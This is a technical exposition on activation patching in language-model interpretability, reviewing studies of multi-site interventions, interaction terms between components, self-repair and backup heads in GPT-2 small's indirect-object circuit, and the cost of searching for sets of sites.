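Layer sweeps at the last token often look as if the variable is passed to that token from earlier ones partway through the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such a sweep for five models, patching the position where each model makes its prediction. The share of patches that produced the source's target token was exactly 0 at layers 0 to 2, and the method detected the target at later layers.

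In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed a value through Llama-3-70B-Instruct in more detail. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what a character believes a container holds. They hypothesize that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, using what they call an ordering ID. This builds on *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), which located such order information in a subspace of the activations. They propose that the last token first receives the ordering ID of the correct drink and then uses it to fetch the drink itself.

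They tested this with a source story that has new drinks and lists the characters and containers in the opposite order. Suppose the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and its answer is coffee. The source answer is tea, the first drink in its story. If the patch copies the drink, the output should be tea. If it copies the ordering ID "first", the output should be beer, which is the answer to neither prompt. Patching the last token between layers 34 and 52 gave the answer expected from copying the ordering ID. Patching it after layer 56 gave the source story's drink in all 80 test cases.

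The same token therefore holds a pointer to the answer at earlier layers and the answer itself at later ones, so patching it at a single layer reveals only one of the two. The 80 cases include only stories that the model answers correctly. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated the pointer from the answer in another way. Their prompts list who loves which food and then ask about one person. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the information the model uses to find the answer accumulates at the last token in layers 16 to 18. They took the last token's vector from a source prompt whose answer was "cod" and patched it into a base prompt that did not contain that word. At the last layer before retrieval, the patch did not make the model answer "cod", which suggests that it copied a pointer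 to something absent from the base prompt. When they patched one layer later, the model answered "cod".

They also found that the last token holds several pointers at once. A positional signal gives the relevant entry's place in the list, a lexical signal identifies the person in the question, and a reflexive signal points directly to the answer word. In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same food. They designed pairs in which the signals led to three different foods, then patched the full vector to see which signal determined the answer. In lists of twenty entries, the positional signal dominated for entries at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for those in the middle.

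A model that combines all three signals predicted the distribution over answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. A model that always picks the entry at the exact position given by the positional signal scored only 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess. A model that uses only a positional signal, but spreads it over neighbouring entries, scored 0.69 to 0.84 depending on which word the question asks for. A network can thus keep several codes for one variable in a single vector. A full-vector patch replaces all of them, but a subspace patch that covers only the positional code leaves the other two at their base values, so it could fail for entries in the middle of the list even though the site is correct.

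### Places that have to match

In the toy networks, patching every site that holds the variable always produces the source's value. This does not hold if the network compares two sites with each other, because changing one site then has a large effect and changing both has none.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found this pattern in LLaMA-30B. A typical prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. They hypothesize that the model adds a vector, the binding ID, to each name and each country, then answers by finding the country whose binding ID matches the name's. They patched each token at all layers, and for names they also patched the following token, which held binding information too. They kept the activations of the other context tokens fixed so that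 a patch could not change how the model represented the rest of the context.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two binding IDs from 500 samples and used it to swap the IDs of the two names, the two countries or both. The accuracies below are for the original pairing of names and countries.

| Exchange | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
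| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left the accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the direction of the change matters. With three names, difference vectors from other tasks also worked to varying degrees. Vectors from the capitals task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and those from a task about short biographies gave 0.47. Chance level was 0.33. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism.

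The joint exchange leaves the answers unchanged because the output depends on whether the binding IDs match, and exchanging both pairs preserves the match. An experimenter who tested only the joint exchange would see no effect at the tokens that determine the answer, and could wrongly conclude that the IDs are irrelevant. A high-level model that contains the two IDs as separate variables predicts all four rows of the table.

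Prakash and colleagues met the same problem in the stories about drinks. When they exchanged the vectors at the character and container tokens, which should hold the ordering IDs, the output mostly did not change as intended. They attribute this to the model copying the IDs to the drink tokens and, through the question, to the last token. A patch at the original tokens then changes both copies, so they still match. When they repeated the patch with the drink tokens frozen at their base values, the model named the other drink for patches in layers 20 to 34. Freezing is part of a joint intervention, and Geiger and colleagues express it as an interchange intervention with the base input as one of the sources.

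In Prakash and colleagues' clearest example, patching two groups of tokens together succeeds where patching either group alone fails. The stories include a sentence about who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know what is in her cup; otherwise the correct answer is "unknown". Bob cannot observe Carla in the original story, but he can in the source story. Working one layer at a time, they patched the visibility sentence, the later question and answer tokens, or both.

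Patching only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the later tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. The passed-along toy network has no such gap, because patching one of the two tokens is enough at every layer. Prakash and colleagues suggest that one copy of an ID stays at the visibility sentence and another goes to the later tokens, and that the model can retrieve the information about Carla only if the two match. On this account, patching only one group creates a mismatch.

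Passing the information along more slowly could produce the same results, with several heads moving it at different layers between 24 and 31. A patch in the middle of this range would then come too late for some heads at the visibility sentence and too early for others at the later tokens. The gap shows that neither group is sufficient on its own, but we can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

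The structure of the graph did not guarantee the joint patch's success. If the two stories differed only in the visibility sentence, patching that sentence and every later token would produce the source's output at every layer, but the joint patch did not work before layer 10. In a replication on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, patching the visibility sentence alone worked up to layer 17, patching the question alone worked after layer 26, and the joint patch worked at every layer. Patching a separating set would give the same joint result, so the two single-group results are more informative.

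### Patching many tokens at once

Some variables depend on evidence that the prompt repeats. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, and the model has to infer the task from them. Cheng and Zhang tried to change this inferred task in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026). They used five examples per prompt and overwrote activations with averages from ten prompts for another task, the source task. They counted a transfer when the model performed the source task on the base prompt's final question.

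Patching the last token of the examples, or the first token of the question, gave 0% transfer at all 28 layers. Patching all tokens of all the examples after layer 8 worked much better for some pairs of tasks. When the base task was to repeat a word and the source task was to write it in capitals, the model followed the source task in 96% of 50 trials. Patching only the answers in the examples gave 94%, while patching only the questions in the examples gave 0%. When the two tasks were swapped, even patching all tokens gave 0%. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the mean transfer was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%.

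Cheng and Zhang also varied the number of answer tokens in the patch for three of the pairs that worked well. Up to seven tokens gave at most 1% transfer, ten gave 10%, and all of them, about 19, gave 90%. They conclude that each token contributes necessary information, which would make this a split variable, but their control experiments fit copies better. Replacing the last example token with zeros at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, and adding noise to it at any layer did no damage. From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier could also identify the task from that token alone with 100% accuracy, though it may only be recognising words typical of the eight tasks. If the model's output depends on something like a majority of the copies, patching a few copies or losing one will have no effect.

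The result that layer 8 works best is less convincing. After layer 0, the example tokens still hold little more than their own embeddings, so copying all of them from a single source prompt would be almost the same as replacing the text of the examples. The model should then perform the source task, since it solves every task at least 96% of the time, but the measured transfer at layer 0 was 5%. The averaging probably explains this, because the mean of ten different words is not a readable example. The peak at layer 8 may therefore show where averaging does the least damage, rather than where the model stores the task. This is a small preprint, and its breakdown of the 56 pairs adds up to 57, so its finer details need independent confirmation.

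*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares patches at the last token with patches that cover all 34 positions of a prompt. Patching the attention output at layer 18 had no visible effect at any single site in the last-token analysis, but it had a prominent effect, averaged over 160 pairs, when the patch covered every position. The paper attributes this to small contributions from several positions. Since the single-site analysis focused on the last token, one influential position elsewhere in the prompt could also explain the result. Patching each of the other 33 positions separately would help distinguish these explanations.

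### Layer windows

Joint patches across layers predate most of these experiments. In 2022, Meng and colleagues patched GPT-2 XL in ten-layer windows, each running from four layers below a central layer to five above it. They chose windows because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, and they inferred that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

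Adding noise to the subject lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring ten MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in a window centred on layer 17, raised it to 15.0%. Restoring the best attention window instead, at the last word of the prompt and centred on layer 32, raised it to 16.5%. If the ten MLP layers contributed equally to the gain of 6.5 percentage points, each would add about 0.65 points, which is easy to miss. We would therefore expect small effects from single layers if the network builds a value from many small additions, without any threshold or redundancy.

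Meng and colleagues also tested how much of the effect at the subject token depends on later MLP layers. They restored the residual stream at one layer while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. At the lower layers, the vector seems to hold what the MLPs need to recall the fact, and to hold the result only at higher layers. A patch at one token can therefore work across a wide range of layers even though the vector's content changes between them.

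Windows make an effect's location less precise. With a ten-layer window, an effect plotted at layer 17 belongs to layers 13 to 22 together, but readers can easily mistake it for an effect of layer 17 alone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses a default window of five layers and explains that the measured effect covers every representation in the window. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, uses windows of two and four layers. It interprets a larger effect as accumulated recovery and cautions that the layers in a window need not all perform the same operation.

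### Does a lack of single-site effects show that the variable is absent?

A researcher who patches many sites one at a time and finds no effect can conclude that the network lacks the variable only if several assumptions hold, and each of them can be false.

One premise is that the researcher has tested each site individually. The claim that "no single site has an effect" can't literally be true of a transformer if the patches cover full vectors and the two prompts have different answers, because the last token's final vector always determines the output. The claim has to be that patching any one site doesn't produce the predicted answer. For a variable such as the correct option's position, that answer differs from the answers to both prompts. Even this weaker claim requires a complete search. Cheng and Zhang name three positions for their single-site tests, and the last token of the prompt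 isn't among them. The term "site" can also cause confusion, because *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) defines it as a set of places, which would make a joint patch a test of one site.

The researcher must also assume that the experiment could have detected an effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. With one row to predict, patching the label token of that row restored 100% of the original output, and none of the other 264 tokens did. With 64 rows, none of the 328 tokens restored the output. The paper attributes the change to a distributed computation, but also notes that the difference between the original and corrupted outputs was small in this setting. Recovery is a fraction of that difference, so it becomes unreliable when the difference is close to zero. The measured output was also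 an average over 64 predictions, so a token that determines one of them can hardly change it.

A related assumption is that the patch delivered the right value. An average over ten prompts may not be a value the network can use, and a full vector may carry other variables that cancel or hide the effect. A subspace may cover only one of several codes at the same site, as could happen with the three pointers in Gemma-2-2B-it.

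Even if the search was complete, the measure was sensitive and the values were right, the argument still assumes that a site with no effect of its own plays no part in the computation. The copied network with three sites and a majority vote is a counterexample, because it uses all three sites but patching any one of them doesn't change the output. Later components may also compensate for a patch, which researchers call self-repair. In the stories about drinks, the patched tokens influenced the answer through two copies whose changes cancelled out, and the effect appeared only when the researchers froze one copy.

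The last assumption is that a network with the variable must hold all of it at one site, which the split network never does. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, neither group of tokens in the visibility experiment was sufficient between layers 24 and 31. Other layers had sufficient groups, but each group contained several tokens, so a search over single tokens might have missed the variable at every layer.

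If a patch gives a site the right value and the output still differs from the network's output on $c$, then by the one-site rule some path carries the variable around that site. The researcher can look for this path by also patching other tokens in the same run. If the value moves from an entity token to the last token, patching both tokens after the same layer is a sensible first choice, because it works whether or not the model has moved the value by that layer.

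## Why a joint patch does not equal the sum of single patches

The effect of patching several sites together is often larger or smaller than the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. The difference is the interaction between the sites. When sites interact, an experimenter can't find their joint effect by patching each site once and adding the results, so joint patches are necessary. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the interaction term for activation patching and measures it in GPT-2 and several larger models.

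### One component, four runs

Take one component $M$, for example an attention head, and a pair of prompts. Let $Y$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. (Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.) $M$ can have its value from the base input or from the source input, and so can everything else in the network. This gives four possible runs:

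| Rest of the network | $M$ from the base | $M$ from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $Y_{bb}$ (unpatched base run) | $Y_{bs}$ |
| Source | $Y_{sb}$ | $Y_{ss}$ (unpatched source run) |

The usual patch compares the two runs in the first row, so its effect is $Y_{bb}-Y_{bs}$. The experimenter can also start from the source run and restore the base value of $M$, which changes the output by $Y_{sb}-Y_{ss}$. If the base is an ordinary prompt and the source a corrupted version of it, researchers call the first procedure noising and the second denoising. It is tempting to treat them as two measurements of the same quantity, but they differ by

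$$\mathrm{INT} = (Y_{bb}-Y_{bs}) - (Y_{sb}-Y_{ss}).$$

INT measures how much the effect of $M$ depends on the state of the rest of the network. In a transformer, the residual connection and the other heads in the same layer always carry some information past $M$, and a patch at $M$ leaves that information at its base value.

### Where the interaction comes from

Let $z$ be the residual-stream vector that $M$ writes to, and let $\Psi(z)$ be the output $Y$ as a function of that vector. Going from the source to the base changes the contribution of $M$ by $\delta_M$ and the contribution of everything that bypasses it by $\delta_B$. If $z'$ is the vector in the source run, the four runs correspond to the corners of a parallelogram, and

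$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_M) + \Psi(z').$$

If $\Psi$ is linear, everything cancels and INT is zero. If $z$ is a single number and $\Psi(z)=z^2$, what remains is $2\,\delta_M\delta_B$, which is the second derivative of $\Psi$ multiplied by both changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain the general version by integrating twice, once along each side of the parallelogram:

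$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_z \lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert.$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is the strongest curvature within it. The interaction is therefore small if the source barely changes the component, if it barely changes the rest of the network, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. This is only an upper bound, so even with large changes and strong curvature, INT can be zero if the output is a function of one change plus a function of the other.

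The bound explains why some experiments find no interaction when base and source differ in a single word, since both changes are then small. It also gives a reason for caution about benchmarks built from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own subspace, so effects usually add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Such models therefore barely test whether a localisation method can handle the interactions that occur in trained models.

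### Two sites, three sites and more

For several sites, write $E(C)$ for the effect of patching every site in the set $C$ during one base run, that is, the unpatched output minus the patched one. With two sites, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

The difference $E(A,B)-E(A)$ is the effect of patching B once A is already patched, so $I(A,B)$ is how much the patch at A changes B's effect. When the effects have the same sign as the total, a positive interaction suggests that the sites can substitute for each other, while a negative one suggests that one site acts through the other, so the second patch has less left to disrupt.

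With three sites there is one term for each pair and one for the whole set:

$$E(A,B,C) = E(A)+E(B)+E(C)+I(A,B)+I(A,C)+I(B,C)+I(A,B,C),$$

$$I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C)-E(A,B)-E(A,C)-E(B,C)+E(A)+E(B)+E(C).$$

In the earlier example of a network that follows the majority of three copies, patching one copy has no effect, and patching two or all three has an effect of 1. Each pairwise interaction is therefore 1 and the three-way interaction is −2, so the joint effect of all three patches is $0+3-2=1$. Someone who measured only single patches and pairs would predict a joint effect of 3.

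The theorem of Vaidyanathan and colleagues states the same for any set:

$$E(C) = \sum_{M\in C} E(M) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2} I(T), \qquad I(T)=\sum_{\emptyset\ne R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}E(R).$$

This identity holds for any network and any choice of $Y$, because each $I(T)$ is whatever the smaller subsets leave unexplained, but it takes an experiment to find which terms are large. Even ten sites have 1,013 interaction terms, so nobody measures them all.

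INT uses the opposite sign convention from $I$. If we treat $M$ as one site and everything that bypasses it as the other, their interaction $I$ equals −INT, so redundancy makes INT negative and $I$ positive.

Whether the effects add also depends on the choice of $Y$. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and each of two patches lowers the lead by 2, with no interaction. Either patch alone leaves the answer unchanged, but both together reverse it. The effects add in logits, but if $Y$ is whether the answer changes, as in interchange intervention accuracy, each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1. A jump in accuracy after adding a second site to the patch is therefore weak evidence that the two sites interact inside the network.

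### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

The best-studied interactions come from a task called indirect object identification. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In 2023, Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to the circuit for this task. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the lower layers detect that "John" appears twice, and where. S-inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to "John", the subject of the second clause. Three name movers copy the remaining name to the output, while two negative name movers lower that name's score. Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name movers, whose contribution became visible only when the three name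 movers were disabled together.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each source prompt uses the same template with three different new names, so no name repeats and the heads that detect repetition have nothing to find. They patched every chosen head at all token positions, which makes each row of this table a joint intervention across layers and positions:

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
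|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of these two effects | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads in one run | 3.68 |

The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Patching all the heads does less damage than patching the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Patching the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has its source values. These 118 heads therefore push the output toward the right name in the normal run and toward the wrong one when the circuit is patched.

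Both prompts end in the same token, so the 144 heads together act as a separating set, and the total of 3.68 is the gap between the two unpatched runs. Patching the 26-head circuit overshoots this gap by about one logit because the remaining heads still process the base prompt and now respond to a mixture that no prompt would produce.

Interactions between pairs of heads can be positive or negative. L8H6 (layer 8, head 6) is an S-inhibition head, and L5H5 is an induction head that supplies it with information. Patching them separately lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and 1.08. Patching both lowers it by about 1.79, which is 0.50 less than the sum, so their interaction is −0.50. The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects repetition.

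The interaction has the opposite sign in another GPT-2 small task, where a prompt states that an event lasted from 1732 to "17" and the model should complete a later year. Patching the second MLP layer (MLP1, counting from 0) lowers the measure by 0.37 and patching the third lowers it by 0.52, but patching both lowers it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. These patches used average activations, but values from individual source prompts gave a similar interaction.

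### When single-site rankings disagree

Experimenters often choose the sites for a joint patch by ranking them on the effect of patching each one alone. Interactions between sites distort these rankings, and the distortion depends on the direction of the patch.

L9H9 is the strongest name mover. Restoring only this head's base value in the source run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Giving the head its source value in the base run lowers the difference by only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. INT accounts for the gap of −2.28. The second name mover, L9H6, drops from second place to 142nd out of 144, and patching it in the base run improves the answer.

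The induction head L5H5 shows the reverse. Restoring it alone in the source run changes almost nothing (0.02), because detecting a repeated name does not help when the heads that use this information have received the wrong inputs. Patching it in the base run lowers the metric by 1.08, the second-largest effect. A search that only restores heads would therefore miss L5H5, and one that only corrupts them would underrate L9H9.

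Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two rankings of all heads, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For indirect objects in the same model, it was 0.92 when the source prompt only swapped the two names and 0.51 when it introduced three new ones. The rankings differed even more in some larger models, with correlations of 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the task about years in GPT-2 XL.

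Choosing similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. When the source prompt only swaps the names, a name still repeats in the same way, so patching the induction heads has little effect and all four drop out of the top 26. The rankings then agree because both leave out part of the circuit.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers found signs of such interactions before they had a formula for them. In 2023, several groups ran ablations, which remove a component's contribution by overwriting its output with zeros, an average or its value on other prompts. An ablation that uses values from one other prompt is an interchange intervention. The groups found that later components partly made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

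McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the attention and MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, using values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. They compared how much removing a layer lowered the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct contribution, which is what its output adds to that logit if nothing else changes. Removing a layer should lower the logit by at least that much, since later layers also lose part of their input. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less.

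"The Hydra Effect" describes two ways that later layers compensate for a removed layer. In its examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly contributes 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation tracked the removed layer's direct contribution most closely, almost all of it came from the MLPs. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

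McGrath and colleagues removed only one layer at a time, so they inferred the interactions between layers from how the contributions of later layers changed. Measuring an interaction directly requires ablating the layers jointly.

### Removing the name movers and their backups together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of name-mover and backup heads in GPT-2 small to zero. Zeroing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Zeroing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so the interaction terms add up to nearly as much as the individual effects.

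The direct contributions of the heads show where the compensation came from:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backup heads gain about 1.1 logits and the other heads gain slightly more, so about half of the repair in these figures comes from heads outside the documented backup group. Those other heads include the two negative name movers, so some of the repair may come from heads that stop opposing the answer.

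To test whether the backup heads' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This caused a further drop of 0.57 logits. The backups were still running, so the further drop comes from preventing their outputs from changing.

They also used joint removal to find backup heads. Let $S$ be the set of heads already removed. For each remaining head $u$, they measured its effect before and after the removal of $S$. In terms of logits, the change is

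$$\big[E(S\cup\{u\})-E(S)\big]-E(u) = \sum_{\emptyset\ne R\subseteq S} I(R\cup\{u\}).$$

One comparison gives the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the removed heads, from pairs upward, without measuring any of them separately. With three name movers in $S$, the sum has seven terms. They ranked heads by how much the size of the effect on the model's whole output distribution grew.

By this score, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by each head's effect in the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other trios of heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output, the figure was about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. However, only four of the top eight heads by this score are known backups, and the method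 requires knowing the primary heads in advance.

### Which heads take over?

Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues complicate this account. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads as behaving like name movers. If these four stand in for the name movers, each should matter more once the name movers are patched. But for three of them (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the interaction with the name-mover group was at most 0.02 logits in either direction. Only the fourth, L10H6, mattered noticeably more, by 0.10 logits.

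This result was almost inevitable for L9H0. Two of the name movers are in the same layer and the third is one layer higher, so patching them cannot change what L9H0 reads or writes. An interaction could arise only through later layers that combine the outputs.

Other backup heads did respond. L10H2 gained 0.26. L11H2, which writes in favour of the wrong name in the intact model, went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. If we add the interactions of all eight heads with the name-mover group, the total is about 1.06 logits, of which L11H2 contributes more than half and the four heads that resemble name movers about a tenth. (This sum leaves out the interactions among the backups themselves.)

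The two papers are therefore compatible on the main point, because the eight heads as a group can interact strongly with the name movers even if most heads that look like spare name movers do not. But "backup" is a poor name for the group if its largest member normally works against the right answer. The numbers also come from different interventions. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero in their main experiments, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied values from another prompt.

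### A counterweight that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a network's apparent response to damage is a fixed property of the intact network. They say some later components always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to the earlier component's signal. Removing that signal also removes the counteraction, so the network seems to repair itself even though nothing has switched on.

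To test this, they vary the strength of the patch. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the earlier component (the core) on the base prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. With the midpoint $m=\tfrac12[a(x)+a(x')]$ and the contrast $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, any value $v$ that an experimenter puts in corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the base value in place, a dose of 0 puts the component at the midpoint, and a dose of −1 is the ordinary interchange intervention. At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ to the right answer. They found that

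$$E_r(\lambda)\approx \mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda \quad\text{for } |\lambda|\le 1,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ makes the component a counterweight.

Their main experiments used true-or-false statements and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The core was one or two neurons per model and accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later directions (single neurons or combinations of them), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, they swapped the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven of these heads followed the line, and all were counterweights.

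The interaction remains under this account. If the contribution of $r$ falls along a line with slope $\gamma_r$, it changes by $-2\gamma_r$ between the unpatched run and the full swap. When a patch on one component changes another component's effect, the two interact, so a fixed gain produces a non-additive joint effect just as a dormant backup does.

We can therefore compare these slopes with the interactions from the earlier sections. The third column of the table below gives the change in each head's effect after patching all three name movers with values from a prompt with new names. The fourth column gives $-2\gamma_r$ for a swap of two name movers between prompts with exchanged names. All values are in logits.

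| Head | Role | All three name movers patched | L9H6 and L9H9 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | +1.52 | +1.77 |
| L11H2 | backup | +0.60 | +0.25 |
| L10H2 | backup | +0.26 | +0.17 |
| L10H6 | backup, resembles a name mover | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| L11H9 | backup | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| L10H1 | backup, resembles a name mover | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H10 | backup, resembles a name mover | −0.02 | +0.04 |

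The sizes differ, as expected from different patches, but the same heads interact strongly with the name movers in both experiments. The largest response by far comes from L10H7, which other researchers had already found to suppress whatever the model is about to predict. This agreement favours the counterweight account for at least the largest term.

Pairwise terms are not always enough. The other negative name mover, L11H10, responded nonlinearly to the name mover swap. When Ahmad and colleagues also swapped L10H7, the response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. The interaction between L11H10 and the name movers therefore depends on whether L10H7 is also swapped, and the three-way term describes this dependence.

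### Does the result depend on how we ablate?

Different ablation methods give different doses. Suppose a head's activation along some direction is 3 on the base prompt and 1 on its partner. The midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0, and the base and partner activations are doses of 1 and −1. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, twice that of a full swap. Replacing it with a dataset average of 2.2 gives a dose of 0.2, which is close to neutral. But for a second pair with activations of 2.1 and 1.9, the same average gives a dose of 2 and strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. With a value from a random prompt, the dose depends on the prompt.

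In GPT-2 small, averages were close to neutral for the typical prompt, but for L9H6 they gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs. Outside this range, the responses level off and no longer follow the line. Studies that report how much a network repaired itself after an ablation therefore average over doses that the researchers did not choose. Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise a related objection to averages. If no input produces the average value, there is no source run to complete the four-run comparison, so INT is undefined.

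These objections apply more to the size of the effects than to their existence. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with zeros, averages, values from random prompts and random noise, and the backup heads ranked above others between 94% and 97% of the time. They also checked whether the effect comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can amplify the remaining components when one is missing. With the scaling factors fixed at their original values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to this rescaling for the models in their true-or-false task. However, agreement between ablation methods cannot settle the dispute, because a fixed counterweight would also respond to every kind of ablation.

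How the response changes with the strength of the intervention is better evidence. A dormant backup should do nothing when the name movers are slightly weakened and respond only when they are weakened further, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, and the average logit reduction from also removing a backup head grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost exactly equal, as a fixed gain predicts, although Gong and colleagues describe them as a gradual recruitment of backups.

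Still, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't establish a straight-line relationship. In the true-or-false task, a slightly curved function predicted the intermediate doses better, and all of these doses lay between points used for fitting. Both groups also report averages over prompts. If a backup switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each prompt, the average would still rise smoothly. This is plausible because the effects vary so much across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the effect of restoring the head varied from prompt to prompt by more than the size of its average.

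To decide between the two accounts, an experimenter would have to plot the response for each prompt separately, using the same heads, prompts and doses for every method. Straight lines for individual prompts would support the counterweight account, and flat stretches followed by jumps would support dormant backups. Each dose should also include a run that holds the later heads at their base outputs, as in the freezing experiment. The difference between the free and frozen runs is the part of the interaction that comes from those heads changing their outputs. The rest comes from how later layers combine outputs that haven't changed. Heads such as L9H0 would serve as a control, because they cannot read from the name movers and their outputs should stay the same at every dose.

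## The cost of searching for the right set of sites, and methods that reduce it

A researcher who suspects that several sites hold a variable usually doesn't know which ones. Trying every combination is impossible even in a small model, so practical methods either test a small share of the combinations or use an optimiser to choose the set. Each shortcut relies on an assumption about how the sites work together and can miss the right set when that assumption is false.

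### Counting the candidates

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a 60-token prompt has 26 × 60 = 1,560 residual-stream sites, not counting separate attention and MLP outputs or subspaces. The table shows how many sets these sites form and how long it would take to run distributed alignment search (DAS) on every set.

| Candidates | Number | Time for DAS on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Single sites | 1,560 | 21 days |
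| Pairs | 1,216,020 | 45 years |
| Triples | 631,519,720 | 23,500 years |
| All subsets | $2^{1560}$, a number with 470 digits | – |

We calculated the times in the table from a measurement by Chang and colleagues, who ran a full DAS search for the two variables of the multiple-choice task, using only the last token of the prompt. For each variable and each of the 26 layers, they trained ten rotations with subspaces of 16 to 1,152 dimensions. These 520 training runs took 510 minutes, or 19.6 minutes per layer. We multiplied this figure by the number of candidates, which assumes that a pair takes no longer than a single site. But a pair has 100 combinations of subspace sizes instead of ten, so the 45 years could become 450.

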